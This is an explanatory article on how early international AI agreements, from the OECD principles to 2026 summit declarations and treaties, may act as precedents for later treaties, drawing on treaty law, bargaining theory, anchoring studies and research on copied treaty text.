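# Early international AI agreements as precedents for later treaties

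## What precedent means between states, and which AI agreements exist

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are texts in which governments, and sometimes companies, commit to common rules for building, testing or using AI systems. The earliest were broad statements of principle, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted in 2019 and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, in 2021. Since 2023 governments have turned to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They have issued summit declarations and collected pledges from companies. They have also opened two treaties for signature, one on human rights and one that founds an international organisation, but have not yet concluded a treaty on frontier AI itself.

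Suppose a dozen states conclude an AI treaty that lets inspectors into companies' laboratories. Some years later, a larger group of states negotiates a second treaty, and half of them never joined the first. The draft has no inspections, and a delegate objects that the first treaty had them. That precedent creates almost no legal obligation for the states that never joined, but it may still change what they sign.

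The first treaty in this case is a reference agreement, an earlier agreement that later negotiators copy, bargain from or compare with their own. The second is a successor agreement, a later agreement on the same or a similar matter, whether or not it has the same parties. The precedent effect is the earlier agreement's influence on the content or reception of the later one, beyond what the parties' interests alone would produce. For example, if the governments at the second negotiation distrust one another and want inspections anyway, the inspection clause will reappear without any influence from the first treaty.

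### Why no state has to follow an earlier treaty

States negotiating treaties have no equivalent of the rule in English and American courts that a higher court's ruling binds lower courts in later cases. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets out the general law. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state (one that is not a party) without its consent. Under Article 35, if the parties intend to place an obligation on a third state, that state must expressly accept it in writing.

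The original parties are also free to agree to different terms later. If all of them join a second treaty on the same subject, the first continues to apply only where it is compatible with the second. If a state belongs to both treaties but some of its partners belong only to the first, it must still keep its promises to those partners, including any on inspections. That state therefore has a reason to want the same terms in the second treaty, but the other states negotiating it can ignore that reason.

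An earlier text can matter in four ways: as law, as a starting position in negotiations, as a source of wording, and as a standard by which legislatures, campaigners and other states judge the later treaty.

### The earlier text as law

Law matters mainly once the second treaty exists and someone has to interpret it. Suppose it requires "independent evaluation" of the most capable models, and two parties disagree on whether this covers unreleased models. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Article 31(3)(c) also requires the interpreter to take account of any relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties. If the first treaty binds both states and defines evaluation to include unreleased models, the party arguing for the broader reading can cite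 that definition.

Lawyers disagree about whether "the parties" in this provision means everyone who has joined the treaty under interpretation or only the states in dispute. In 2006, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel on genetically modified crops held that it meant every WTO member. The panel therefore did not have to consider an international protocol on biosafety, which several members had not joined, though it accepted that such treaties could help to show what a word ordinarily means, as a dictionary does. The WTO's Appellate Body had already used other treaties in roughly that way in 1998, when it read "natural resources" to include living creatures such as sea turtles. One treaty it cited was the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the United States, one of the litigants, had not ratified. On the panel's reading, a first AI treaty among a dozen states would rarely carry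 weight as a rule in interpreting a second treaty among a hundred, but it could still be used as evidence of what a term ordinarily means.

Article 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows "supplementary means of interpretation", chiefly a treaty's preparatory work and the circumstances in which states concluded it. An interpreter may use these to confirm a meaning, or to determine one when the ordinary method leaves it ambiguous or obscure or leads to a manifestly absurd result. If the records show that the drafters took their evaluation clause from an earlier treaty, a tribunal can consider what the clause meant there. If they considered that treaty's inspection clause and left it out, the omission is also evidence of what they intended. A delegate's objection during negotiations becomes part of the record that later interpreters can use.

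An earlier treaty may also come to bind outsiders if its rules become customary law, meaning rules that states follow in practice and accept as law. Custom binds states generally, without signature, and Article 38 preserves the possibility that a treaty rule can become custom. The standard test comes from the International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969), a dispute over how West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands should divide the seabed. Denmark and the Netherlands relied on a 1958 convention that set the boundary at equal distance from the two coasts, unless the states agreed otherwise or there were special circumstances. Germany had signed the convention but never ratified it. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the equidistance rule had become custom and bound Germany anyway.

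The Court rejected the argument by eleven votes to six. It held that a treaty rule must first be of a "fundamentally norm-creating character", meaning that it could form the basis of a general rule of law. Very widespread and representative participation in the treaty might then be enough, even after a short time, if it included the states whose interests were specially affected. If the argument relies on what states have done since the treaty, their practice must be extensive and virtually uniform, including that of the specially affected states, and must show a general recognition that a legal obligation is involved. Equidistance fell short on each point. The 1958 convention made it secondary to a duty to reach agreement, added an exception for special circumstances and let states make reservations to it. Denmark and the Netherlands cited about fifteen boundaries, but more than half involved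 states that were, or soon became, parties to the convention. For the rest, nothing showed that governments had drawn the line because they thought the law required it.

This test is hard to meet for AI because the specially affected states are, on any plausible view, the United States and China. A treaty without those two could gather a hundred ratifications and still fall short on participation. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, describes China as the only country besides America with genuine frontier capability. Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), a report on five years of AI safety talks without progress, includes a political version of the same point from a project named AI100, which holds that rules against AI risks are possible only if Washington and Beijing cooperate.

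Inspections are also poorly suited to becoming customary law. They depend on an inspectorate, a procedure and a list of sites that all belong to one treaty, and a state outside that treaty has no inspectors to admit. So the delegate in the example cannot say that the first treaty made inspections the law for every state, and probably never will be able to. A general duty to warn other countries of a dangerous AI incident would arguably be more likely to become custom.

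### Bargaining, wording and yardsticks

The remaining three routes need no legal rule. In bargaining, the delegate can point to the first treaty's inspections, treat their absence from the new one as a concession, and ask for something in return. Without that precedent, she would have to persuade the others to add them. The earlier terms may also become a focal point, an outcome that parties settle on because each expects the others to expect it. Her opponents can reply that the first treaty covered fewer states or older models, or that its inspections did not work.

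Wording also passes from one agreement to another, but less noticeably. Drafters who need a definition of "serious incident" at short notice will often take one that other governments' lawyers have already cleared. Text reused almost word for word is called boilerplate, and it can bring an old compromise into a new treaty without anyone arguing for it again.

People outside a negotiation can also use an earlier agreement as a yardstick. A legislature that has to approve the second treaty, a campaign group and a government that stayed away can all ask why the second treaty is weaker than the first. Commentators already compare AI agreements with older ones. The leaders of the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, and The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) compared it unfavourably with the 1963 hotline between Washington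 and Moscow. Both sides in 1963 understood what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas the two governments now have no shared definition of an AI incident and have not settled what each must report. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, in a commentary that PYMNTS summarised as *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), are more encouraging, citing nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and climate policy as proof that states can act together. Neither piece depends on whether the older agreement binds anyone who is negotiating now.

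A text can last even if it never had legal force. According to the Indian Express article, a UN group of governmental experts produced eleven voluntary norms in 2015 for how states should behave in cyberspace. The next round of talks deadlocked, and in 2018 the General Assembly set up two parallel groups, one sponsored by Russia and the other backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the eleven norms in 2021, so rivals can keep using a common text after they stop agreeing on much else. The case is weaker evidence that the text constrained them, since repeating a voluntary norm commits a state to little, and the permanent UN mechanism that followed is still non-binding.

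### Signatories, parties and legal force

A signatory is an actor that has signed a text, which may or may not bind it in law, while a party is legally bound by the agreement. The difference is large for AI agreements, though newspapers tend to use the two terms interchangeably.

Signing a treaty is usually only the first step toward being bound by it. The state then consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, an international act that many constitutions allow only after a vote in parliament. Acceptance, approval and accession have the same effect as ratification. Even then, the treaty binds the state only once it enters into force, often after a fixed number of ratifications. Between signing and ratifying, a state must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. This limited duty ends if the state makes clear that it does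 not intend to join.

The Council of Europe, in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, calls its 2024 convention on AI and human rights the world's first internationally binding legal text on the subject. "Binding" describes the type of text, not whether it is in force. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed as signatories the European Union and twenty states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, so two years after it opened for signature it had no parties in the strict sense.

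The steps between signing a treaty and being bound by it take time and can fail. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*, but the EU's Council still had to approve. North Macedonia signed in May 2026, and Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција* explained that the next steps were to carry out a pre-ratification analysis and align national law.

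The agreement to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, is at a similar stage. Representatives of 29 countries signed it on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, followed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November 2026 as the date it takes effect, but gives the same date for the Russian government resolution that adopted it, so the date may apply only to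 the resolution.

A document's title does not determine whether it is legally binding. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation" (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 1972). A "declaration" can therefore be a treaty if the states meant it to create legal obligations, and even a press release can be called an "accord". *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of the Republic of Finland (2026) published on 21 September, carries the names of 22 leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission. They ask for mandatory testing of models before release, which The Jakarta Post reported as a demand for binding measures in *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The Call itself is not legally binding, as Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders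 call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

Understandings between two leaders can be even looser, because there may be no common text. After the September summit, the White House and the Chinese foreign ministry issued separate statements. The American statement, quoted in The Korea Times's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", throughout. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes an agreement that humans should take part in any military decision that AI makes, while the Chinese news agency Xinhua reports Xi as saying, more broadly, that AI should remain under human control. A later negotiator who wanted to cite that understanding would have to choose between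 these accounts.

The Vienna Convention applies only to treaties between states, so it doesn't cover agreements with companies. Companies can sign pledges, which are usually not legally binding, or contracts, which are binding under national law. The accord that AI companies accepted at the White House in September 2026 is a pledge, which Trump called "morally binding". In October, the Council of Europe (2026) announced a framework cooperation agreement with Microsoft. This is not a treaty between states either, so any legal force it has depends on its terms and governing law.

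The table lists the main AI agreements from 2023 to December 2026.

| Date | Agreement | Kind of signatory | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary AI commitments | Companies | Non-binding |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima Process code of conduct | G7 governments, for developers to follow | Non-binding |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | States and the EU | Non-binding |
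| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | States and the EU | Non-binding |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Companies | Non-binding |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | States and the EU | Treaty; not in force in late October 2026 |
| November 2024 | US–China statement on human control of nuclear weapons | Two states, no signed text | Non-binding |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | States and international organisations | Non-binding |
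| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with binding EU law |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | States and international organisations | Non-binding |
| July 2026 | Agreement establishing WAICO | States | Treaty; China first to approve, entry into force unclear |
| September 2026 | A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Political leaders | Non-binding |
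| September 2026 | US–China AI incident channel and dialogue | Two states, separate statements | Political understanding |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Companies and the US President | Non-binding |
| October 2026 | Council of Europe–Microsoft framework | International organisation and company | Cooperation agreement; not a treaty between states |
| November 2026 | US–China understanding on humans in military AI decisions | Two states, separate accounts | Political understanding |

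## How an earlier agreement shapes later bargaining

The best-known explanation of why precedent sways negotiators is in *The Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Thomas Schelling, first published in 1960. Schelling (1980) starts by observing that most negotiations have a range of outcomes that both sides would prefer to no deal. Anywhere within that range, each side could do better by holding out, because the other would give way rather than lose the deal. Both sides know this, so neither has an obvious reason to settle on one outcome rather than another.

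What each side will accept depends on what it expects the other to insist on, and the other side is making the same guess about it. Schelling argues that these guesses converge on a focal point, an outcome that stands out from the alternatives. It may be a round number, an equal split, a river on a map, or the terms of the last deal.

Schelling tested the idea with informal games in which players had to match each other's choices without talking. He asked one group where in New York they would go to meet a partner they could not contact, and a majority chose Grand Central Station, nearly all of them at noon. The games in which the players' interests conflicted are closer to treaty talks. In one, two players won money only if they picked the same letter out of five. One player proposed R, and the organiser then cut off communication. R paid the other player $2, while L would have paid $5.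 Eight of the nine people given the other player's role chose R anyway, since no other letter had been mentioned and they had no way to suggest one.

Schelling thought that focal points still influence negotiators who can talk to each other, though less strongly. He observed that one strike settlement or debt settlement often sets the pattern for the next. Several Middle Eastern oil-royalty deals converged on a fifty-fifty split within a few years of the Second World War. Precedent, he wrote, has an influence that "greatly exceeds its logical importance or legal force". A precedent also gives negotiators a place to stop making concessions. Someone who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can plausibly refuse to go further, but if they go to 49, the other side will expect more. An earlier treaty offers a similar stopping place, and its defenders can ask "If not here, where?", as Schelling put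 it.

This account is weakest where it applies findings from games in which players cannot communicate to open talks. Schelling called his sample unscientific, and his examples from real bargaining are anecdotes. He accepted that similar circumstances sometimes explain similar settlements, and that focal points may differ once people can speak.

### An invented example: how many inspection days?

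Suppose that two states, A and B, are negotiating a treaty on AI laboratories and have agreed on everything except x, the number of inspection days a year. A wants more days and B wants fewer. In this invented example, A gains x − 20 from the treaty and B gains 60 − x, where zero is the value of having no treaty. A will therefore refuse fewer than 20 days, and B will refuse more than 60. Between those limits, their gains always add up to 40, so no number of days is better than another for the two states combined.

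If both states are equally able to hold out, they split the gain evenly. Setting x − 20 equal to 60 − x gives x = 40 days, so each state gains 20.

Now suppose an earlier treaty set 30 days. State A would prefer 40, but it has to justify the change, which may mean commissioning a technical study, losing goodwill or accepting a delay. Let k be the total loss from these, in the same units as the gains, and suppose State A bears it as soon as it reopens the number. State A gains 10 at 30 days and 20 − k at 40 days, so it presses for 40 only if k is below 10. If k is 12, it accepts 30 days, ten fewer than it would have got without the earlier treaty.

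| Inspection days | Gain to State A | Gain to State B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (earlier treaty) | 10 | 30 |
| 40 (equal bargaining), if State A has to justify the change | 20 − k | 20 |
| 70 (a different earlier treaty) | 50 | −10 |

The same reasoning works for any earlier number p between 20 and 60. One day is worth one unit to each state, so whichever state prefers 40 gains the distance between p and 40 by reopening the question, and pays k to do it. The earlier number survives if

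k ≥ |40 − p|

The states would keep any precedent from 35 to 45 days if k were 5, and any from 28 to 52 days if k were 12.

A precedent of 70 days fails because State B would lose 10 by accepting it and would rather have no treaty. State A knows this, so 70 cannot be the number that each expects the other to accept. The two go back to ordinary bargaining and arrive at 40 if k, the loss a state takes by setting the old number aside, is small. If k is above 20, neither state will reopen the question, because a 40-day treaty is worth only 20 to each of them. They then end up with no treaty, although dozens of numbers would have suited both.

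The size of k matters a great deal, and Schelling's discussion of concessions suggests why it might be large. A negotiator who makes a concession worries that the other side will think her weak, so she needs an "excuse", a reason for moving that her opponent also finds persuasive. If State B moves from 30 days to 40, it will want a reason why it won't have to move again to 50, and State A has to supply that reason. Evidence that the newest models take longer to inspect would be enough and would make k small, but merely stating that 30 days is too few probably wouldn't be.

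### Anchoring, a different effect with similar results

A first number can also influence people without helping them to coordinate, because people's estimates drift towards a number they have already seen. Psychologists call this anchoring. If State A's negotiator reads "30 days" in an earlier treaty before working out how long an inspection takes, her own estimate may be lower than it would have been otherwise. This could happen even if State B's delegation has never heard of that treaty, whereas a focal point works only if both sides know about it and each knows that the other does.

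The two effects also differ at 70 days. State B will never accept that number, so it cannot serve as a focal point, but it might still make 45 days seem moderate and so raise the result above 40.

Most of the evidence on anchoring in negotiation concerns opening offers. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) pooled 374 results from 90 studies with about 16,000 participants. People who made the first offer did better than those who waited, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Ambitious first offers beat moderate ones by about 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect. But ambitious offers also led to more failed negotiations and left the other side less satisfied, each by about 0.4 standard deviations.

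These averages probably overstate how much an old treaty could affect later bargaining. Journals publish significant results more readily than null ones, and most of the tests that Petrowsky and colleagues ran on the results for deal value pointed to this bias. After some corrections for it, the advantage of making the first offer almost disappeared. The effect of ambitious offers also became less certain, although the team reproduced it in two new experiments with about 2,100 people. The effects on deal value were also smaller in negotiations over several issues than in those over a single issue, and treaties nearly always cover many issues.

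The settings were also very different from diplomacy. All but eight of the 374 results came from written scenarios, laboratories or classrooms, and nearly all concerned a single deal between people who would not negotiate again. The Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* summarises a related criticism by Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School, that some studies left out failed negotiations and that volunteers may be keener to reach a deal than real negotiators are. Governments, by contrast, can often manage without a treaty for years.

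Another, more basic mismatch is that an opening offer comes from a negotiator who wants something, while a number in an old treaty is already available to both sides. Petrowsky and colleagues excluded such outside numbers. An older and much smaller meta-analysis, *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, included some and found a significant effect on the deals people reached in simulated negotiations.

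Corporate loans offer a closer parallel, with real money at stake. Lenders charge a company extra interest, called a credit spread, for the risk that it won't repay. In *Anchoring on Credit Spreads* (2015), Dougal, Engelberg and colleagues compared companies' new loans with the terms of their previous ones. Companies paid more than their current condition justified if spreads had fallen since the last loan, and less if spreads had risen, so the new price stayed too close to the old one.

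The researchers considered several explanations and judged anchoring the most plausible. An earlier draft, *Anchoring and the Cost of Capital* (2010), reported that the effect was strongest when the last loan was recent, the bank was the same and the company had kept its chief executive or finance director. That pattern would also fit Schelling's account, since a banker and a finance director who agreed the last loan together both remember its terms and know that the other does. The loan data don't separate the two explanations, and finding identical numbers in two treaties wouldn't separate them either.

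### "You accepted this before"

Negotiators also use earlier agreements to make claims about fairness. Suppose State B allowed 50 inspection days in a treaty with a third country. State A can say that B has already shown it can accept 50, and that A deserves the same treatment. This argument depends on who accepted the earlier terms. If B had not been a party to the earlier treaty, 50 could still be a focal point, but A couldn't accuse B of inconsistency.

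Such claims also give states a reason to be stubborn early on. Schelling mentions the negotiator's familiar defence that if he did it for you, he would have to do it for everyone else. State B may refuse to give the third country 50 days, even if it could tolerate that, because it expects State A to ask for the same next.

An earlier agreement may influence later bargaining more through expectations than through a sense of fairness. In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues studied games in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money. In the "ultimatum" version the other player can refuse, and then neither gets anything; in the "dictator" version the other player cannot refuse. Proposers often give away more than pure self-interest would suggest, and Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the main cause was expectations and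 strategy, not a private taste for equality. On that reading, "you accepted this before" works largely because it sets both sides' expectations. This is similar to Schelling's view that a fair outcome gets part of its force from being easy for everyone to pick out.

Concern for fairness can also lead to conflict, as Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found in their bargaining experiments in *Reasons for Conflict*. They also found that people cared about the intentions behind an offer. State B might accept 50 days as a sensible norm but reject the same 50 days if it thinks State A is exploiting an old concession. An appeal to precedent can therefore backfire in a way that a purely numerical focal point would not.

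### When the earlier terms are likely to hold

The inspection example shows that a precedent can have more influence when the range of acceptable outcomes is wider. If State A would accept no fewer than 39 days and State B no more than 41, the earlier treaty could move the result by a day or so at most. With a range from 20 to 60, it could decide half the gain. The precedent's position within the range also matters. Xue (2017), in a thesis on bargaining experiments, notes that focal points lose their power as the payoffs become more unequal. A precedent of 22 days would leave State A with a gain of only 2 against State B's 38, giving A a strong reason to resist it whatever others expected.

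The two cases also have to look alike. The loan results suggest this, since the old terms had the most influence when the lender and the executives were the same. A delegate negotiating an inspection treaty can argue that the earlier agreement covered government laboratories, not company ones. Each difference that the other side accepts as relevant lowers k.

A single clear precedent guides later bargaining better than several do. In one of Schelling's games, two people with different incomes had to divide a tax bill without communicating, and most players divided it in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most players chose an equal split instead, because income no longer stood out. Schelling suggested that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can deliberately add definitions and considerations until no outcome is obvious. If one earlier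 treaty set 30 inspection days and another set 50, State A and State B would each prefer a different number, and neither number would be the obvious choice.

Finally, someone has to demand an explanation for the change. If the two governments negotiate in secret and never publish the number of inspection days, State A has fewer people to satisfy, and k falls. But if the treaty needs a vote in parliament, State B's opposition can ask why the government gave up ten more days than last time. Schelling makes a similar point about reputation, which a negotiator can put at stake only if outsiders can see both the original position and the final result. Large packages also lower k. If State A offers something on export controls at the same time, State B can present 40 days as part of a trade rather than a retreat from 30.

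### Does precedent only record who was stronger?

Even if the arithmetic is correct, precedent may not explain much. Perhaps the first treaty set 30 days because State B was the stronger party. If State B is still stronger, bargaining will produce 30 days again even without any precedent effect.

Schelling's own examples are open to this objection. One concerns the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration, the relief agency set up during the Second World War. Governments considered many formulas for members' contributions and settled on the simplest, 1 per cent of gross national product, which was also the one the United States preferred. Schelling acknowledged this but thought it perhaps helped his case as much as it hurt it. In his view, much of the skill in bargaining lies in making a favourable outcome look like the natural one before formal talks begin. A powerful state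 can do that more easily than a weak one, so focal points often favour powerful states.

Separating the effect of an earlier agreement from the effect of the pressure that produced it requires a case where the pressure has gone but the terms remain. Roth and Schoumaker created one in a laboratory in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (1982). They had 30 students bargain in pairs over how to divide lottery tickets, with one player competing for a $40 prize and the other for $10. Each ticket gave its holder a one per cent chance of winning. Two divisions had an obvious claim to be fair. An even split gave both players the same chance of winning, while giving 20 per cent of the tickets to the $40 player and 80 per cent to the $10 player gave both the same expected winnings, $8.

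Each student played 25 games. In the first 15, one group unknowingly faced a computer that pushed them towards the 20–80 division, and a second group faced one that pushed them towards the even split. A control group played only against one another. There were no computers in the last ten games. Students in all three groups played against other members of their own group and could see how each opponent had behaved in five earlier games.

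The three groups reached different deals, even though the rules and prizes were now the same for everyone and standard bargaining theory implied that their results should converge. When they reached a deal, the $40 players averaged 27 per cent of the tickets in the first group, 50 per cent in the second and 43 per cent in the control group. These differences did not shrink significantly over the ten games. The terms that earlier opponents had imposed persisted because each player now expected the others to insist on them.

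The experiment is good evidence that expectations alone can keep old terms in place, at least for a while, but it is much weaker evidence about states. Each group had only ten students, the stakes were small, and the organisers displayed every player's past record on the screen. Governments change leaders and forget, and they have staff whose job is to look for reasons to reopen a bad deal. The corporate loans show a similar lag outside the laboratory, but in prices rather than treaty terms.

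The inspection example suggests how large such a lag could be. Suppose State B was stronger when the first treaty set 30 days, and the two states are now equals. Bargaining alone would give 40, but the states stay at 30 because State A's gain of 10 would be less than k, which is 12. If State A keeps gaining strength until bargaining alone would give 45, it gains 15 and loses 12 by reopening the number, so it will insist on a change. In this example, the old treaty's terms can differ by at most k days from what the current balance of power would produce.

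## How much treaty text is copied, and why

The number of inspection days takes up one line of a treaty, but most of the rest is prose, and negotiators can copy whole pages of it from an earlier agreement without arguing over them. Political scientists have measured how often this happens in preferential trade agreements, in which countries give one another better market access than they give outsiders. Hundreds of these agreements exist in English and cover much the same subjects, so software can compare them in bulk.

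In 2008 Canada and Peru signed an agreement whose annexes on government purchasing contain the "Schedule of Colombia", although Colombia was not a party. Canada was negotiating with Colombia at about the same time. *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?* (Allee and Elsig, 2015) attributes the error to sloppy pasting between treaties. The error is unusually clear evidence of copying, because neither Canada nor Peru could have wanted those words. Most shared wording is harder to interpret, since governments with similar interests might have agreed to similar clauses anyway.

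### Counting shared runs of words

Single words are little use for detecting copying, because every treaty contains "party" and "shall". Researchers therefore look for runs of several words in the same order, usually five or six. Suppose that an AI treaty contains this invented clause:

"Each Party shall notify the other Parties of any serious incident within ten days of its discovery."

A later treaty repeats the clause but changes "ten" to "three". The clause has 17 words, so it contains 13 runs of five consecutive words (1 to 5, 2 to 6, and so on up to 13 to 17). "Ten" is the thirteenth word, so changing it alters the last five runs. The other eight, from "Each Party shall notify the" to "of any serious incident within", appear in both treaties.

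One way to score the match is to count the words in runs that both clauses share, ignoring short runs. The first twelve words form one shared run. "Days of its discovery" also appears in both clauses, but at four words it is too short to count. The score is 12 out of 17 words, or 71 per cent.

Another measure, cosine similarity, compares the two lists of runs. If no run occurs twice in the same clause, the formula is

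similarity = s / √(m × n)

where s is the number of shared runs, and m and n are the numbers of runs in each clause. Here it gives 8 / √(13 × 13), or about 0.62. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no run in common score 0.

| Change in the later clause | Shared runs | Words in shared runs | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 13 | 17 of 17 (100%) | 1.00 |
| "ten" becomes "three" | 8 of 13 | 12 of 17 (71%) | 0.62 |
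| "shall" becomes "may" | 10 of 13 | 14 of 17 (82%) | 0.77 |

Replacing "shall" with "may" makes notification optional, but it lowers both scores less than the shorter deadline does. The drop is smaller only because "shall" comes near the start of the sentence, where fewer runs contain it.

### Most trade agreements closely match another one

Allee and Elsig applied this kind of matching to 211 trade agreements signed between 1954 and 2009. Each had two parties, one of which could be a bloc such as the European Union. They compared every agreement with those from the same year or earlier, which made 22,351 pairs, and counted any run of five or more shared words as a match. For each agreement, they then identified the other agreement that matched it most closely.

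On average, an agreement shared 58% of its text with its closest match, and the median was 69%. The mean is lower because the agreements fall into two groups. The most common overlap was 85 to 89%, while most of the agreements with little overlap were below 20%, with few just above that. Changing the matching rule did not change the results much. In a sample of comparisons, counting runs of three words raised the average overlap by 7 points, and requiring a whole sentence to match lowered it by 10.

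The 2019 published version of the paper covers several hundred agreements. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?*, at least one hundred of them take 80% or more of their contents from a single existing treaty. The share is even higher in important chapters, and negotiators copied some of these word for word.

Not every close match is a precedent. The highest scores in the 2015 paper, 99%, are for Albania's agreements with Bosnia and Herzegovina and with Moldova, both signed in 2003. Each is the other's closest match. If Albania's officials drafted them side by side, neither was a reference agreement for the other. The order is clearer for the European Community's 1973 agreement with Norway, which shared 93% of its text with the Community's 1972 agreement with Switzerland and Liechtenstein. The paper left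 out most annexes and the longest treaties, partly because the software handled long documents poorly, so the percentages describe the main text of short and medium-length agreements.

*The Language of Institutional Design* (Kim 2015) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that trade agreements have very little text in common. The average pair shared less than 4%, and the median pair less than 1%, even though Kim counted runs as short as four words. Kim included annexes, where countries tend to list their own products and exceptions, but most of the gap probably comes from averaging over all pairs rather than choosing the closest match. If the drafters of a new agreement take 80% of it from one of a hundred earlier agreements and nothing from the others, its closest match is 80% but its average match is 0.8%.

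The two results are compatible because trade agreements fall into many small families with nearly identical wording, rather than following a single world text. For the precedent effect, similarity to the closest match is the more useful figure, because a negotiator needs only one earlier text to copy.

### Countries mostly copy themselves

Allee and Elsig found that almost all pairs of agreements that overlapped by 85% or more had a country or bloc in common. For example, Turkey signed separate agreements with Slovakia and the Czech Republic in 1997 that were 96% the same. Kim found that the articles on public procurement in Turkey's agreements with Albania (2006) and Serbia (2009) differ by only three words, "of this Article".

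Text can also pass between treaties with no party in common. The procurement article in a 2001 agreement between Ukraine and Macedonia reappears, with small grammatical changes, in the 2003 agreement between Albania and Moldova. Allee and Elsig saw a similar pattern among pairs of agreements whose text overlapped by 70 to 80%, many of which involved different countries in the same region.

When a country uses the same text in two treaties, it may have copied both from a model rather than one from the other. Many governments keep an unsigned model text for negotiating investment treaties. *Last Year's Model?*, a paper on investment arbitration, describes these models as boilerplate that a government can use as its opening position. In 1991 Lawrence Eagleburger of the US State Department assured the Senate that an investment treaty with the Republic of Congo did not differ from the American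 model. Two treaties drafted from the same model will match even if nobody looked at the earlier one. The shared text then reflects one government's longstanding interests rather than the influence of precedent.

A shared source creates the same difficulty. Allee, Elsig and Lugg (2016), in *The Presence of the World Trade Organization within Preferential Trade Agreements*, traced WTO wording through later trade agreements. Two agreements that both borrow from the WTO will resemble each other even if neither copied the other. Among the agreements with the most copied text, the second-closest match often overlapped by 80% or more as well. If the apparent source had never existed, very little might have changed, since drafters could have found much the same words in several other places.

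### Saving effort

The simplest reason to copy is that writing a treaty is slow and expensive. *Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements*, by Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal, lists several benefits of reusing a clause. Drafters need fewer lawyers, and negotiators can settle on the familiar wording instead of arguing over small details. A state that has already adapted its domestic law to the clause doesn't have to do so again, and it has some idea of how others will interpret the clause. These benefits grow with use, because each treaty that contains the clause gives later drafters more experience to draw on.

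The rival explanation is power, since a strong state may insist on its own wording to spread the rules it prefers. Calling a clause "standard" is a way of telling the other side that it isn't open to discussion. Peacock and colleagues mention one case of resistance, in which the United Kingdom sought its own trade deals after Brexit and some prospective partners demanded that it drop the standard human rights terms of EU agreements.

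To test the two explanations, they took 348 English-language trade agreements adopted between 1989 and 2009, of which 135 had provisions on labour rights and 107 on the environment. They removed country names from those provisions, broke the text into five-word sequences, and treated two agreements as linked if their cosine similarity was at least 0.50. A labour clause that is similar in the US agreement with Jordan and the US agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic scores 0.65. The labour provisions produced 470 links, about three and a half per agreement, but the environmental provisions produced only 47.

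They then fitted a statistical model that adds agreements to this network in the order in which states signed them. It estimates how different features change the odds that two agreements will be linked. Five features made a significant difference in both subjects:

- Provisions that already had many links were more likely to gain another.
- If two agreements had no member in common, the odds of a link were about 80% lower for labour and 88% lower for the environment.
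- Each additional year between two agreements reduced the odds, by about 20% for labour and 13% for the environment.
- If two agreements also matched closely as whole texts, the odds of a link were about 15 times as high for labour and nearly 7 times as high for the environment.
- If two agreements came from the same region, the odds were nearly three times as high.

Wealth was the main measure of power, and agreements that shared a rich member were not significantly more likely to be linked than agreements that shared a poorer one. Peacock and colleagues concluded that states copy primarily to save effort, and that power is not systematically important.

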